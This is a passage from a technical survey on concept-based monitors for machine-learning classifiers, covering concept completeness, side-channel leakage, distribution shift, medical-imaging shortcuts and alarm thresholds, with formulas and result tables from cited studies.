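Even if every concept score is accurate, a monitor can miss an error because its list lacks the concept needed to detect it. Suppose a car's object detector reports a person in a hundred image patches, of which ninety show people and ten show mannequins. All hundred show a head, an arm, a torso, a leg and a hand, so they share the concept vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A rule that uses only these concepts must treat all the patches alike, so it either raises no alarm and misses all ten mannequins, or raises a hundred alarms, ninety of them false. Raising alarms at random would still flag people and mannequins at the same rate.

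Better concept detectors would not help, because the scores are already right. A more powerful decision layer would not help either. If $c$ stands for the true concept values and $y$ for the label, the highest accuracy that any decision layer can reach is

$$\sum_c \Pr(c)\, \max_y \Pr(y \mid c)$$

which is 90% here. Separating the two groups takes another concept, such as "visible joints", or another source of information, such as a thermal camera. Soft scores might also separate them, but only through leakage.

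### Measuring completeness

A concept set is complete if it suffices for the decision. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a network's accuracy remains when all information has to pass through the concepts. They split a trained network into a first part, which turns an input $x$ into activations $\Phi(x)$, and a second part $h$, which turns the activations into an answer. Each concept is a direction in activation space, and the concept scores $v(x)$ measure how closely each region of the input matches each direction. A small network $g$ tries to rebuild the activations from these scores, and $h$ then computes an answer from the rebuilt activations. If $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

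$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \text{accuracy}\big(h(g(v(x)))\big) - a_r}{\text{accuracy}\big(h(\Phi(x))\big) - a_r}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve the network's full accuracy, and 0 means predictions from them are no better than guessing. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

One missing concept can reduce the score to 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept is equally likely to be present or absent. If the set omits one of the concepts, the others give no information about the label.

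The completeness score can also be high when a monitor is useless. Suppose a black-box monitor classifies 99 of the hundred patches correctly, while random guessing would classify 50 correctly. A monitor using the body-part concepts classifies 90 correctly, so their completeness is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(0.99 - 0.50) \approx 0.82$, even though it detects no mannequins. Accuracy is a poor basis for the score when errors are rare. A score based on AUROC would be 0, because the concepts separate mannequins from people no better than chance.

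High accuracy does not prove that the named concepts are sufficient, either. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that some bottleneck models were over 85% accurate on 100 classes of photographs even when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law. In these models, a matrix $W_c$ turns the image vector $z$ into concept scores, and another matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into a label. Since $W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z$, the two steps are equivalent to one linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept detector so that accuracy depends on the choice of concepts. They also propose testing, before training, whether a few concepts stand out for each image. This test can expose an irrelevant list, but the five body parts would probably pass it because they are relevant to people,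 even though they are insufficient.

Giving the decision layer true concept values instead of predicted scores avoids leakage. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using pictures of 50 kinds of animal. A linear classifier identified every animal from the true values of 85 concepts, but only 76.2% from nine. Better concept detectors could not have raised the second figure, because the classifier already had the true values of those nine concepts.

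*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure. It removes concepts from a trained model in order of importance, then restores them in the same order, and tracks the model's accuracy. A model scores well if its accuracy falls and recovers quickly. This shows whether the model's decisions depend mainly on a few concepts, but a model could score well and still lack a concept that a safety rule needs.

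### Concepts that explain a classifier may not explain its alarms

A monitor's concepts need to be sufficient to explain its alarms, and concepts that explain the classifier's answers may not be. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) measured this difference for black-box detectors that reject unfamiliar images.

They ran the classifier and the detector on the original activations, then on activations rebuilt from concept scores. For the classifier, they computed the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. For the detector, they defined detection completeness, which uses AUROC:

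$$\eta_{\text{det}} = \frac{\max_g \text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the concepts have a detection completeness of 0.67, the detector's AUROC on the rebuilt activations is about 0.77.

People also need to be able to see from the concept scores why the detector accepted one image and rejected another. Choi and colleagues therefore measure concept separability, which is high when accepted and rejected images have clearly different scores. With $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ for the average scores of accepted and rejected images, and $S_w$ for the spread within the two groups, it is

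$$J = (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})^\top S_w^{-1} (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})$$

Their method learns the concepts without labels. It starts with 100 directions in activation space and adjusts them to maximise, in simplified form,

$$\text{classifier fit} + \lambda_1 \,\text{coherence} - \lambda_2 \|\Phi - \hat{\Phi}\|^2 - \lambda_3 (S - \hat{S})^2 + \lambda_4 J$$

Here $\hat{\Phi}$ stands for the rebuilt activations, $S$ for the detector's score on the original activations and $\hat{S}$ for its score on the rebuilt ones. The coherence term favours concepts whose best-matching image regions resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. After training, the researchers removed near-duplicate concepts and interpreted the rest by looking at their matching regions, for example as "dolphin-like skin".

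The classifier recognised 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy. For unfamiliar images in training, Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photographs without any of these animals. They tested five detectors on 3,772 animal pictures and on unfamiliar images from three other collections, two of scenes and one of textures. The table gives results for one of the scene collections. "Classifier only" marks concepts learned with Yeh and colleagues' earlier method, which ignores the detector.

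| Detector | Classification completeness, classifier only | Classification completeness, both | Detection completeness, classifier only | Detection completeness, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

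Concepts that were almost complete for the classifier lost between a fifth and a third of each detector's advantage over guessing. On textures, their detection completeness was 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for concepts learned for both the classifier and the detector. The concepts learned for both were also slightly better for the classifier. A concept list that explains a classifier well may therefore not explain the alarms of a monitor running beside it.

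A likely reason is that a classifier only has to tell animals apart, while the detector has to tell a collie from anything the classifier might mistake for one. For images labelled "collie", the most important classifier-only concepts were vaguely dog-like, while the new ones included "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face".

Part of the improvement may come from having more concepts. In one comparison, the new method was left with 100 distinct concepts and the earlier one with 44. The separability results are also hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues report them as improvements over the classifier-only concepts, so those concepts should score zero, but the table lists them at 0.44 to 0.69. The concepts learned for both still score much higher, from 1.8 to 2.8. Giving separability too much weight made the concepts less coherent, and so harder for people to understand.

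Choi and colleagues explain a decision by comparing an image's concept scores with the average for accepted images of the same class. The detector wrongly accepted one scene as a collie because the scene, which contained something furry, scored high for "furry dog skin". It also rejected a horse that the classifier had called a collie. The horse's scores did not fit the collie average, which pointed to the classifier's mistake.

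The researchers did not test these explanations on users. They list as a limitation that training requires unfamiliar images, although altered versions of the animal pictures worked almost as well for the one detector they tried. The black-box detector still raises the alarms, so the concepts explain the alarms but do not improve them.

### Adding named concepts

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, notes that when people supply the concepts, it is unclear which ones are still missing. This makes it hard to fix an incomplete set by adding concepts.

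A language model can suggest candidate concepts. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Bhan, Choho and colleagues had a small language model list the topics of each training text. They then merged similar topics, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", into broader concepts. Their method adds these concepts to a text classifier one at a time, starting with the most important. During training, a side channel also gives the decision layer information that the concepts lack. When the side channel's share of the decision stops falling, the method treats the list as complete and removes the side channel.

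With BERT as the language model, the better of two versions came within 0.3 percentage points of the black-box classifier's accuracy on news, encyclopedia entries and film genres, using only 12 to 16 concepts. On medical abstracts, it reached 59.2% with ten concepts, compared with 62.7% for the black box. The best rival methods reached 61.4% with 57 concepts and 60.5% with 100, so ten may have been too few. The side channel's share can stop falling because the remaining candidate concepts don't help, even if an important concept is still missing.

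Alshami and colleagues note that adding concepts can improve completeness but make a model harder to interpret. In a monitor, every new concept also needs a reliable detector. Suppose a detector for "visible joints" fires on eight of the ten mannequin patches and five of the ninety people. The monitor would then catch eight mannequins with five false alarms, a big improvement over the original choice between no alarms and a hundred. If the detector fired on half the people, most of that benefit would disappear.

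### Unnamed concepts and side channels

Developers can also let the model learn unnamed concepts to cover what the list lacks. Marcou and colleagues added 20 such concepts to models whose lists they had deliberately shortened. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concept scores, full list | 69.6% | 92.3% |
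| Hard concept scores, short list | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| True values of the short list | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Short list and 20 unnamed concepts | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Black-box network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The unnamed concepts restored nearly all the accuracy lost by shortening the lists. On animals, accuracy was well above what a linear classifier achieved with the true values of the nine named concepts, so the unnamed ones must have supplied much of the missing information. On birds, however, the true values of the 22 named concepts would have supported 84.9% accuracy, so errors in the concept scores were a bigger problem than missing concepts. A longer list may help there because related attributes, such as the colours of the breast and the underparts, let the decision layer compensate for a wrong score.

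When a model also uses unnamed concepts, the explanation covers only part of its decision, and correcting the named concepts can lose its effect. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 unnamed concepts with ordinary training, correcting the named ones left accuracy on birds almost unchanged. They solved this with an extra training term, much like Espinosa Zarlenga's, that keeps the model responsive to corrections. Their model also learns which named and unnamed concepts vary together, so correcting "black wings" can also shift related unnamed concepts.

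*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also learns unnamed concepts, but then tries to match them with named candidates. This can restore a readable explanation only if a suitable name is among the candidates.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They replace the side channel's values with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as an average over the training data, and count how often the answer stays the same:

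$$\text{SIS} = \Pr(\hat{y}_{\text{with side channel}} = \hat{y}_{\text{without}})$$

Models trained only for accuracy had a low Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the decision layer was flexible enough to use them. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for relying on the side channel. In a model that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted much of the weight to named concepts such as "gray hair".

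The penalty hurts performance more when the decision layer is too simple. For example, a linear layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so it needs a side channel even though the two concepts determine the answer. A more flexible layer removes that need but makes the decision rule harder to read.

For monitors, SIS has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose a side channel lets the monitor catch eight of the ten mannequins with no false alarms. Disconnecting it would change only eight of the hundred decisions, so SIS is 92%, even though every alarm depended on the side channel. Developers should therefore also compute the score for alarms alone, where it would be 0%. A monitor could also make each decision with and without the side channel, and notify the operator when an alarm depends on unnamed evidence.

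### Selecting a small sufficient set

A large pool of automatically discovered concepts may be nearly complete but far too long to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select a small set from such a pool. They start with the features of a sparse autoencoder and a black-box classifier, the "teacher", which uses the same underlying activations. They then build a concept model step by step:

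1. Find the inputs on which the concept model's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. Find the regions of those inputs that matter to the teacher but not to the concept model.
3. Among the features active in those regions, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.
4. Retrain the concept model and repeat until it is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

In one run on everyday photographs, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws better. The final model is also trained to answer from only the first few concepts in the list. It needed two concepts to recognise one picture of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95% confidence.

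Across six image collections, the concept models used 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. With randomly chosen concepts, they used 231 and were 2.1 points less accurate than the teachers. On news topics, about 94 concepts gave an accuracy of 90.4%, the same as a linear classifier with 31,477 features.

Skin lesions were the hard case, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. A sufficient set can therefore contain several hundred concepts, which a clinician could hardly review for each lesion.

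The method chooses concepts because they reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the concept model will probably copy it. It also can't select a concept that the autoencoder never learned. After selection, an automated system names the concepts and tests its guesses on generated or edited images. Stammer and colleagues warn that a person should still check the names, and list this as future work. Until someone does, the results show that the selected features are sufficient, but not that they are named correctly.

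### Hazards that nobody listed

All these remedies require data that contain the missing distinction. If the training and test images contain no mannequins, leaving mannequins off the concept list won't lower any completeness score, and a side channel will have no examples from which to learn the difference. Even a completeness score of 1 is therefore no evidence about hazards that are missing from the data.

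Rules that describe what a normal case must contain cover unforeseen hazards better than rules that describe what is forbidden. GAVEL's hand-written rules describe forbidden combinations, so misuse that no rule describes can pass. The body-part monitor lists what a person should show, so it can reject a shadow or a rubbish bag even if no engineer thought of either. Such rules are useful wherever designers can specify the normal case. However, they raise false alarms about unusual but harmless cases, such as a pedestrian in a long coat, and still fail to reject mannequins.

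A black-box novelty alarm, such as an out-of-distribution detector, does not need a list of hazards. Used alongside a concept monitor, it can flag objects and scenes that look unlike the training data. It is less likely to flag mannequins because they look so much like people, so it only partly compensates for missing concepts.

It also adds false alarms, which will probably outnumber the real ones if unlisted hazards are rare. This may be acceptable if an alarm makes the car slow down slightly or saves the image for review, but not if it triggers emergency braking.

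The system should distinguish the two kinds of alarm, because a novelty alarm gives an operator much less to check. Concepts like those of Choi and colleagues can add some detail, for instance that an image labelled "collie" lacks the usual fur, but they can't identify an object that no concept describes.

Novelty alarms can also help complete the list of concepts. If reviewers keep finding mannequins among the saved images, an engineer can add the concept "visible joints", label examples and train a detector for it. Mannequins that look familiar enough to avoid the novelty alarm will never reach the reviewers this way, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm.

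## Distribution shift

Engineers build concept detectors, rules and alarm thresholds from data they already have. Conditions in use may differ from that data, for example because of snow, a new scanner or patients from another country. This difference, called distribution shift, can make an input unfamiliar, the monitored model's output wrong, or the outcome unsafe. A monitor that detects one of these problems can miss the other two.

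### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

Three invented driving cases show that none of the three implies another.

| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Wrong output | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its first snowfall, a car detects the van ahead and keeps its distance | yes | no | no |
| On a familiar road, the detector labels a truck as a bus, and the car keeps its distance anyway | no | yes | no |
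| On a familiar road, the detector correctly reports a pedestrian who has stepped out too close for the car to stop | no | no | yes |

An out-of-distribution detector looks for the first kind of event, and a check on body parts looks for the second. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for the third in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited use, because these inputs don't necessarily lead to safety violations.

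Their monitor starts from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how quantities may change over time. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. If $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time $t$, the requirement's robustness value over the next few seconds is

$$\rho = \min_t \,(d_t - 0.5)$$

The value $\rho$ is positive if the car meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if the car violates it. The monitor predicts the car's path, computes $\rho$ and puts a margin of error around it. It raises an alarm if the resulting range includes negative values.

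Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin. In its standard form, it widens the margin after the true value falls outside the range and narrows it after the value falls inside. This keeps the long-run share of misses close to a chosen rate, whatever the data look like. Suppose the monitor predicts a $\rho$ of 0.8 with a margin of 0.3. The lowest plausible value is 0.5, so there is no alarm. If poor recent predictions on a wet track have widened the margin to 1.0, the lowest plausible value is −0.2, which triggers an alarm.

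Wide margins cause false alarms, so the monitor also keeps training its predictor on new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with a small autonomous car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones. Adaptive conformal prediction achieved its guarantees where other uncertainty measures did not. With continued training, the monitor had high recall and raised timely alarms with less loss of precision.

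An alarm about distance is easy for an operator to understand. But the method requires checking each prediction against the actual outcome soon afterward. A car can measure its actual distance a moment later, while a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a chatbot's operator may never learn whether a conversation led to harm.

### Why concepts may outlast labels

Wheels look much the same in every city, but taxis are yellow in one city and black in another. A network trained to recognise taxis directly from pictures of the first city may rely on the colour yellow. A concept bottleneck model could instead learn that a taxi has wheels and a lit roof sign, which would still be true in the second city.

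This works only if the relation between concepts and label, $\Pr(y \mid c)$, stays the same under the shift and the concept detector still recognises each concept. If the relation changes, the decision layer will be wrong even with perfect concept scores. A detector trained on dry roads, for example, may not recognise a wheel half buried in snow.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested the idea by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against one kind of background. For example, all robins might be against the sky. In testing, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models, although it had been more accurate on the original photographs.

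In training, the background predicted the species perfectly but was much less predictive of any single concept. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appeared in front of many backgrounds. Even so, the share of concepts the detectors got wrong rose from about 3% on the original photographs to about 7%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

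### Leakage poisoning

The bottleneck protects against a misleading background only if the background can't affect the decision by another route, such as a side channel. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) showed that under distribution shift, a side channel can make the decision wrong even after a person has corrected every concept, a failure called leakage poisoning.

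In the invented body-part monitor, the probability of a person was $\sigma(2s - 5)$, with $s$ as the sum of the five scores. Suppose engineers add a side channel $r$, so that the probability becomes

$$\sigma(2s - 5 + r)$$

In daylight, $r$ stays between −1 and 1 and makes the monitor slightly more accurate. In fog, which was missing from the training data, $r$ falls to −8. An operator sees a pedestrian in the patch and sets all five body parts to 1. The probability is then $\sigma(10 - 5 - 8) = \sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$, so the monitor still rejects a real person. Without the side channel, the probability would be 0.99.

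Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect on pictures of birds and animals, among others. They used the full concept lists and shorter ones containing a quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts. To create a shift, they changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to the minimum or maximum. The table shows accuracy on these noisy images, first without corrections and then with every concept corrected.

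| Model | Animals, full list | Animals, short list | Birds, short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 16% → 99% | 15% → 70% | 5% → 80% |
| Named and unnamed scores | 17% → 99% | 18% → 29% | 5% → 24% |
| Concept embedding model | 20% → 45% | 17% → 35% | 7% → 45% |
| Same, trained with simulated corrections | 16% → 65% | 20% → 42% | 8% → 78% |
| MixCEM | 18% → 100% | 17% → 84% | 12% → 90% |
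| Estimated best from true concepts alone | 100% | 76% | 88% |

The concept embedding model is the clearest example. With all 85 animal concepts corrected, it was 99% accurate on clean images but only 45% accurate on noisy ones, even though those concepts fully determine the animal. Correcting a concept selects the "present" or "absent" version of its vector, but the model computes both versions from the image, so the noise still affects both.

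The ordinary bottleneck model recovers because each correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed number. Once a person has corrected every concept, the decision layer receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one, so the accuracy is the same. This argument applies only if a correction can set the score to 0 or 1. Versions with unbounded raw scores became less accurate on the short lists as people corrected more concepts.

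### Bounded intervenability

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections, which they call bounded intervenability. Let $S$ be any set of concepts that a person has corrected, and $c_S$ their true values. The model's accuracy after the correction should be at least as high as that of the best possible classifier that sees only those values:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat{p}(y \mid x, c_S)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y \mid c_S)\big]$$

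Here $\hat{p}(y \mid x, c_S)$ is the probability that the corrected model assigns to the true label. The inequality has to hold for any test data, however unfamiliar, so a model that also sees the image should never do worse than one that uses only what the person said.

A model can recover from a shift and still not meet this standard. On the short animal list, the ordinary bottleneck model with corrected concepts reached 70% accuracy on both clean and noisy images, below the 76% that the true concepts support. That 76% bound is an estimate from a small network trained on true concept values. On clean images, correcting the concepts lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 70%, probably because the corrections removed leaked information.

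The standard also doesn't help when nobody is available to make corrections. Before correction, no model in the table was right on more than about a fifth of the noisy images.

### How MixCEM limits its side channel

MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, keeps a side channel but reduces its influence when the concept detector is unsure. Each concept has one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for all images. The side channel adds a vector $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image. For "present", the result is

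$$c_i^+ = \bar{c}_i^+ + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^+(x)$$

where $\bar{c}_i^+$ is the fixed vector, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, and $H$ is its entropy in bits:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Entropy is highest when the detector is completely unsure. At a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08, so 92% of the side channel's vector gets through. At 0.9, 53% gets through, and at 0.5, nothing does. The model then mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors in proportion to $\hat{p}_i$. When a person corrects the concept, the decision layer receives only the vector for the correct value. If fog has made the detector unsure about a pedestrian's head and hands, corrections to those concepts reach the decision layer with little interference.

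Training adds a penalty for label errors the model makes when it predicts from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone. It also switches off side channels at random so that the decision layer learns to work without them. Giving the added penalty too little weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images, so the entropy formula isn't the only reason corrections work.

On the full bird list, correcting a fifth of the concept groups raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 17% to 62%, and correcting two fifths raised it to 91%. Corrections also helped MixCEM more than the competing models when images were blurred, shrunk or rotated. In another test, the models were trained to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, then tested on the same task with photographed house numbers. With all the available concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 0.31 higher than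 the concept embedding model's.

But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the changed-background test on birds with the full concept list, and ordinary bottleneck models beat MixCEM when nobody made corrections. This fits their explanation that fixed concept representations block irrelevant information such as the background. MixCEM did better with the short list, which left out more of the information the model needed.

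MixCEM's safeguard depends on the detector having low confidence when it is wrong. If a new camera makes the detector wrongly report "no head" with 99% confidence, the side channel stays almost fully open. The MixCEM paper also notes that a person cannot correct a concept if the shift has made it unrecognisable to people too.

### Misleading cues in medical images

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources of shift in medical imaging: the type of image, the body area, the view, the image quality, the way staff take and process images, the disease, and the group of patients. For instance, a child's chest X-ray is out of distribution for a model trained on adults.

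Medical models often rely on cues that work only in their training data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that responded to the markers showing the left or right side of an X-ray. Swapping a marker for one more common in the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that all their models trained on one large collection still did better than chance.

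Bottlenecks built from medical knowledge are meant to exclude spurious cues. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for visible signs of each disease, scored images for those signs with BioViL, a medical vision-language model, and trained a linear decision layer on the scores. In one test, the normal training X-rays came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over. In the test images, the age groups were swapped.

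| Misleading cue | Linear classifier on BioViL's image vectors | Label-free CBM | Model of Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71.6% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Age | 9.4% | 32.9% | 50.7% |
| Age, with 10% exceptions in training | 13.7% | 35.8% | 53.4% |
| Source of the images | 51.1% | 47.4% | 62.4% |

The linear classifier's 9.4% means it had learned to recognise age almost perfectly. The concepts removed most of that harm, but 50.7% is about what guessing would score on a balanced test with two possible answers, so it is not evidence that the model could recognise disease in these patients. On four ordinary X-ray collections, the two models scored within two percentage points of each other. The results also depend on the VLM. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) reports that MedCLIP, another medical VLM, did about as well as general-purpose CLIP on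 these tests, while BioViL showed promising results.

### Changing hospitals

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tests the same idea on a larger scale. Its model, KnoBo, uses 150 concepts that GPT-4 drew from medical papers, phrased as questions such as "Is there lung collapse?" The researchers used a language model to label each concept as present or absent from the reports that came with a large collection of chest X-rays, then trained a separate detector for each concept on those labels. Skin images had no reports, so they used captions written by GPT-4V instead. They also used a language model to specify whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalised weights that conflicted with those specifications.

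The researchers made five X-ray tests and five skin tests, each with a misleading cue that they reversed after training. In one X-ray test, the cue was which of two collections the image came from, and in one skin test, it was whether the image came from Barcelona or Vienna. Each table cell gives accuracy with the cue as in training, then with the cue reversed.

| Model | X-ray collection | Skin, hospital | Average of X-ray tests | Average of skin tests |
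|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned black-box network | 99.9% / 0.1% | 99.2% / 10.0% | 96.7% / 17.0% | 95.6% / 47.6% |
| Linear classifier on image vectors | 99.6% / 6.8% | 100% / 27.1% | 95.2% / 30.7% | 91.9% / 52.1% |
| Network trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 95.0% / 31.8% | 99.6% / 27.9% | 86.9% / 55.1% | 88.9% / 59.1% |
| Bottleneck with concepts fitted to each training set | 98.4% / 14.9% | 100% / 8.6% | 93.5% / 34.8% | 89.9% / 51.4% |
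| KnoBo's concepts and a side channel | 99.6% / 8.2% | 100% / 26.8% | 95.2% / 30.6% | 92.2% / 52.0% |
| KnoBo | 91.6% / 52.3% | 88.2% / 77.5% | 89.7% / 58.8% | 86.0% / 70.5% |

KnoBo is the most robust on average, but two other rows show that a bottleneck alone offers little protection. When a model fitted its concepts to each training set, its performance fell almost as sharply as the black-box network's. The model with a side channel behaved almost exactly like the linear classifier on image vectors, which suggests that its named concepts hardly affected its predictions.

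On X-rays, much of KnoBo's advantage seems to come from its training data. A network trained on the same concept data without a bottleneck averaged 55.1% accuracy with the cue reversed, compared with KnoBo's 58.8%. On skin images, the bottleneck made a bigger difference. The medical papers added little. Concepts that GPT-4 wrote without any documents gave an average accuracy 1.4 percentage points lower on the X-ray tests and about the same on the skin tests.

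On five skin-image datasets without a deliberate cue, KnoBo averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the black-box network. On the equivalent X-ray datasets, it was slightly more accurate than that network. Two medical students rated a sample of its X-ray concepts 3.7 out of 4 for relevance, but only 2.8 for how easily they could be verified from an image.

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo as a classifier, but their figures allow an estimate of how well it would work as a monitor. Suppose it ran beside the black-box network on the skin images from two hospitals and raised an alarm whenever the two models disagreed. With the cue reversed, it would catch between 75% and 86% of the network's errors, and at least 88% of its alarms would flag actual errors. With the cue as in training, it would raise an alarm on at least 11% of images, and at most about 6% of those alarms would flag actual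 errors. On the X-rays from two collections, it would catch only about half of the network's errors after the reversal.

A complete reversal is harsher than most real moves between hospitals. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* cites a milder case. Earlier models that predict radiological signs along with malignancy had an AUROC of about 0.992 on a public collection and 0.923 at an independent institution. Even with this milder shift, the chance of ranking a benign nodule above a malignant one rose about tenfold.

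Correction by clinicians is not a reliable fix either. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting concepts on unfamiliar medical images often requires specialist knowledge and does not consistently improve results across datasets.

### What happens to alarm thresholds

A shift can make a monitor's threshold wrong even if the monitor still ranks outputs as well as before. Suppose the alarm scores of correct outputs follow a bell curve, and those of wrong outputs follow the same curve two standard deviations higher. An engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of correct outputs trigger an alarm. Then a new camera moves every score up or down by one standard deviation.

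| Scores in use | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in testing | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| All one standard deviation higher | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| All one standard deviation lower | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 |

The upward shift produces many false alarms, which operators would notice. The downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor raises few alarms while missing three quarters of the errors. Neither shift changes AUROC, so a good AUROC at a new site does not show that the old threshold still works.

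Distribution shift also undermines guarantees that depend on calibration, such as the one for Joren and colleagues' conceptual safeguard. Restoring such a guarantee at a new hospital requires labelled cases from that hospital.

Rules that compare two concepts may need less adjustment than fixed thresholds. If fog lowers an image's similarity to every phrase by the same amount, "wheels > ears" gives the same result as before, while a fixed threshold for "wheels" may fail. But fog could easily hide a truck's wheels more than its outline, which would change the comparison too.

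### Uncertain concepts as an alarm

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept predictions were much more uncertain on noisy bird pictures than on clean ones. MixCEM uses this uncertainty to control its side channel, but a monitor could also use it to raise an alarm, for instance when the average entropy of its $k$ concepts is high:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} H(\hat{p}_i)$$

Such an alarm would be easier to interpret than an ordinary novelty alarm. An operator could see that the monitor's confidence was high for the torso but low for the head and hands, and check whether something was hiding them.

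Uncertainty can be high even when an input is familiar. Hong and colleagues separate uncertainty that comes from the data, such as two diseases that look alike, from uncertainty caused by a poor model or an unfamiliar input. A faint shadow on an ordinary X-ray can therefore trigger the same alarm as an X-ray from an unknown machine. The cause hardly matters for abstention, since a doctor should probably look at both X-rays, but an engineer deciding whether to recalibrate the system would need to know it.

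Low uncertainty on shifted inputs is the bigger problem. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that several common measures of uncertainty, including softmax confidence, can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs and become less reliable under shift. Novelty detection would probably fail too in the reversed hospital tests. Both hospitals' images and both diagnoses were in the training data and only their combination was new, so no single image needed to look unusual. The black-box network was wrong on 90% of the skin images in those tests.

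## Monitoring object detection and planning in driving

A car can meet rain, mud on the lens and low sun on a single trip. If a monitor mistakes any of these for a missing head or wheel, it will raise false alarms. Keser and colleagues designed their body-part monitor to withstand such changes. It takes four steps for each object that the car's object detector reports:

1. It cuts the reported box out of the image and resizes it.
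2. A filter turns the crop into a single-channel picture of its edges.
3. A small concept bottleneck model classifies this picture using ten concepts: the five body parts for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if this class differs from the object detector's.

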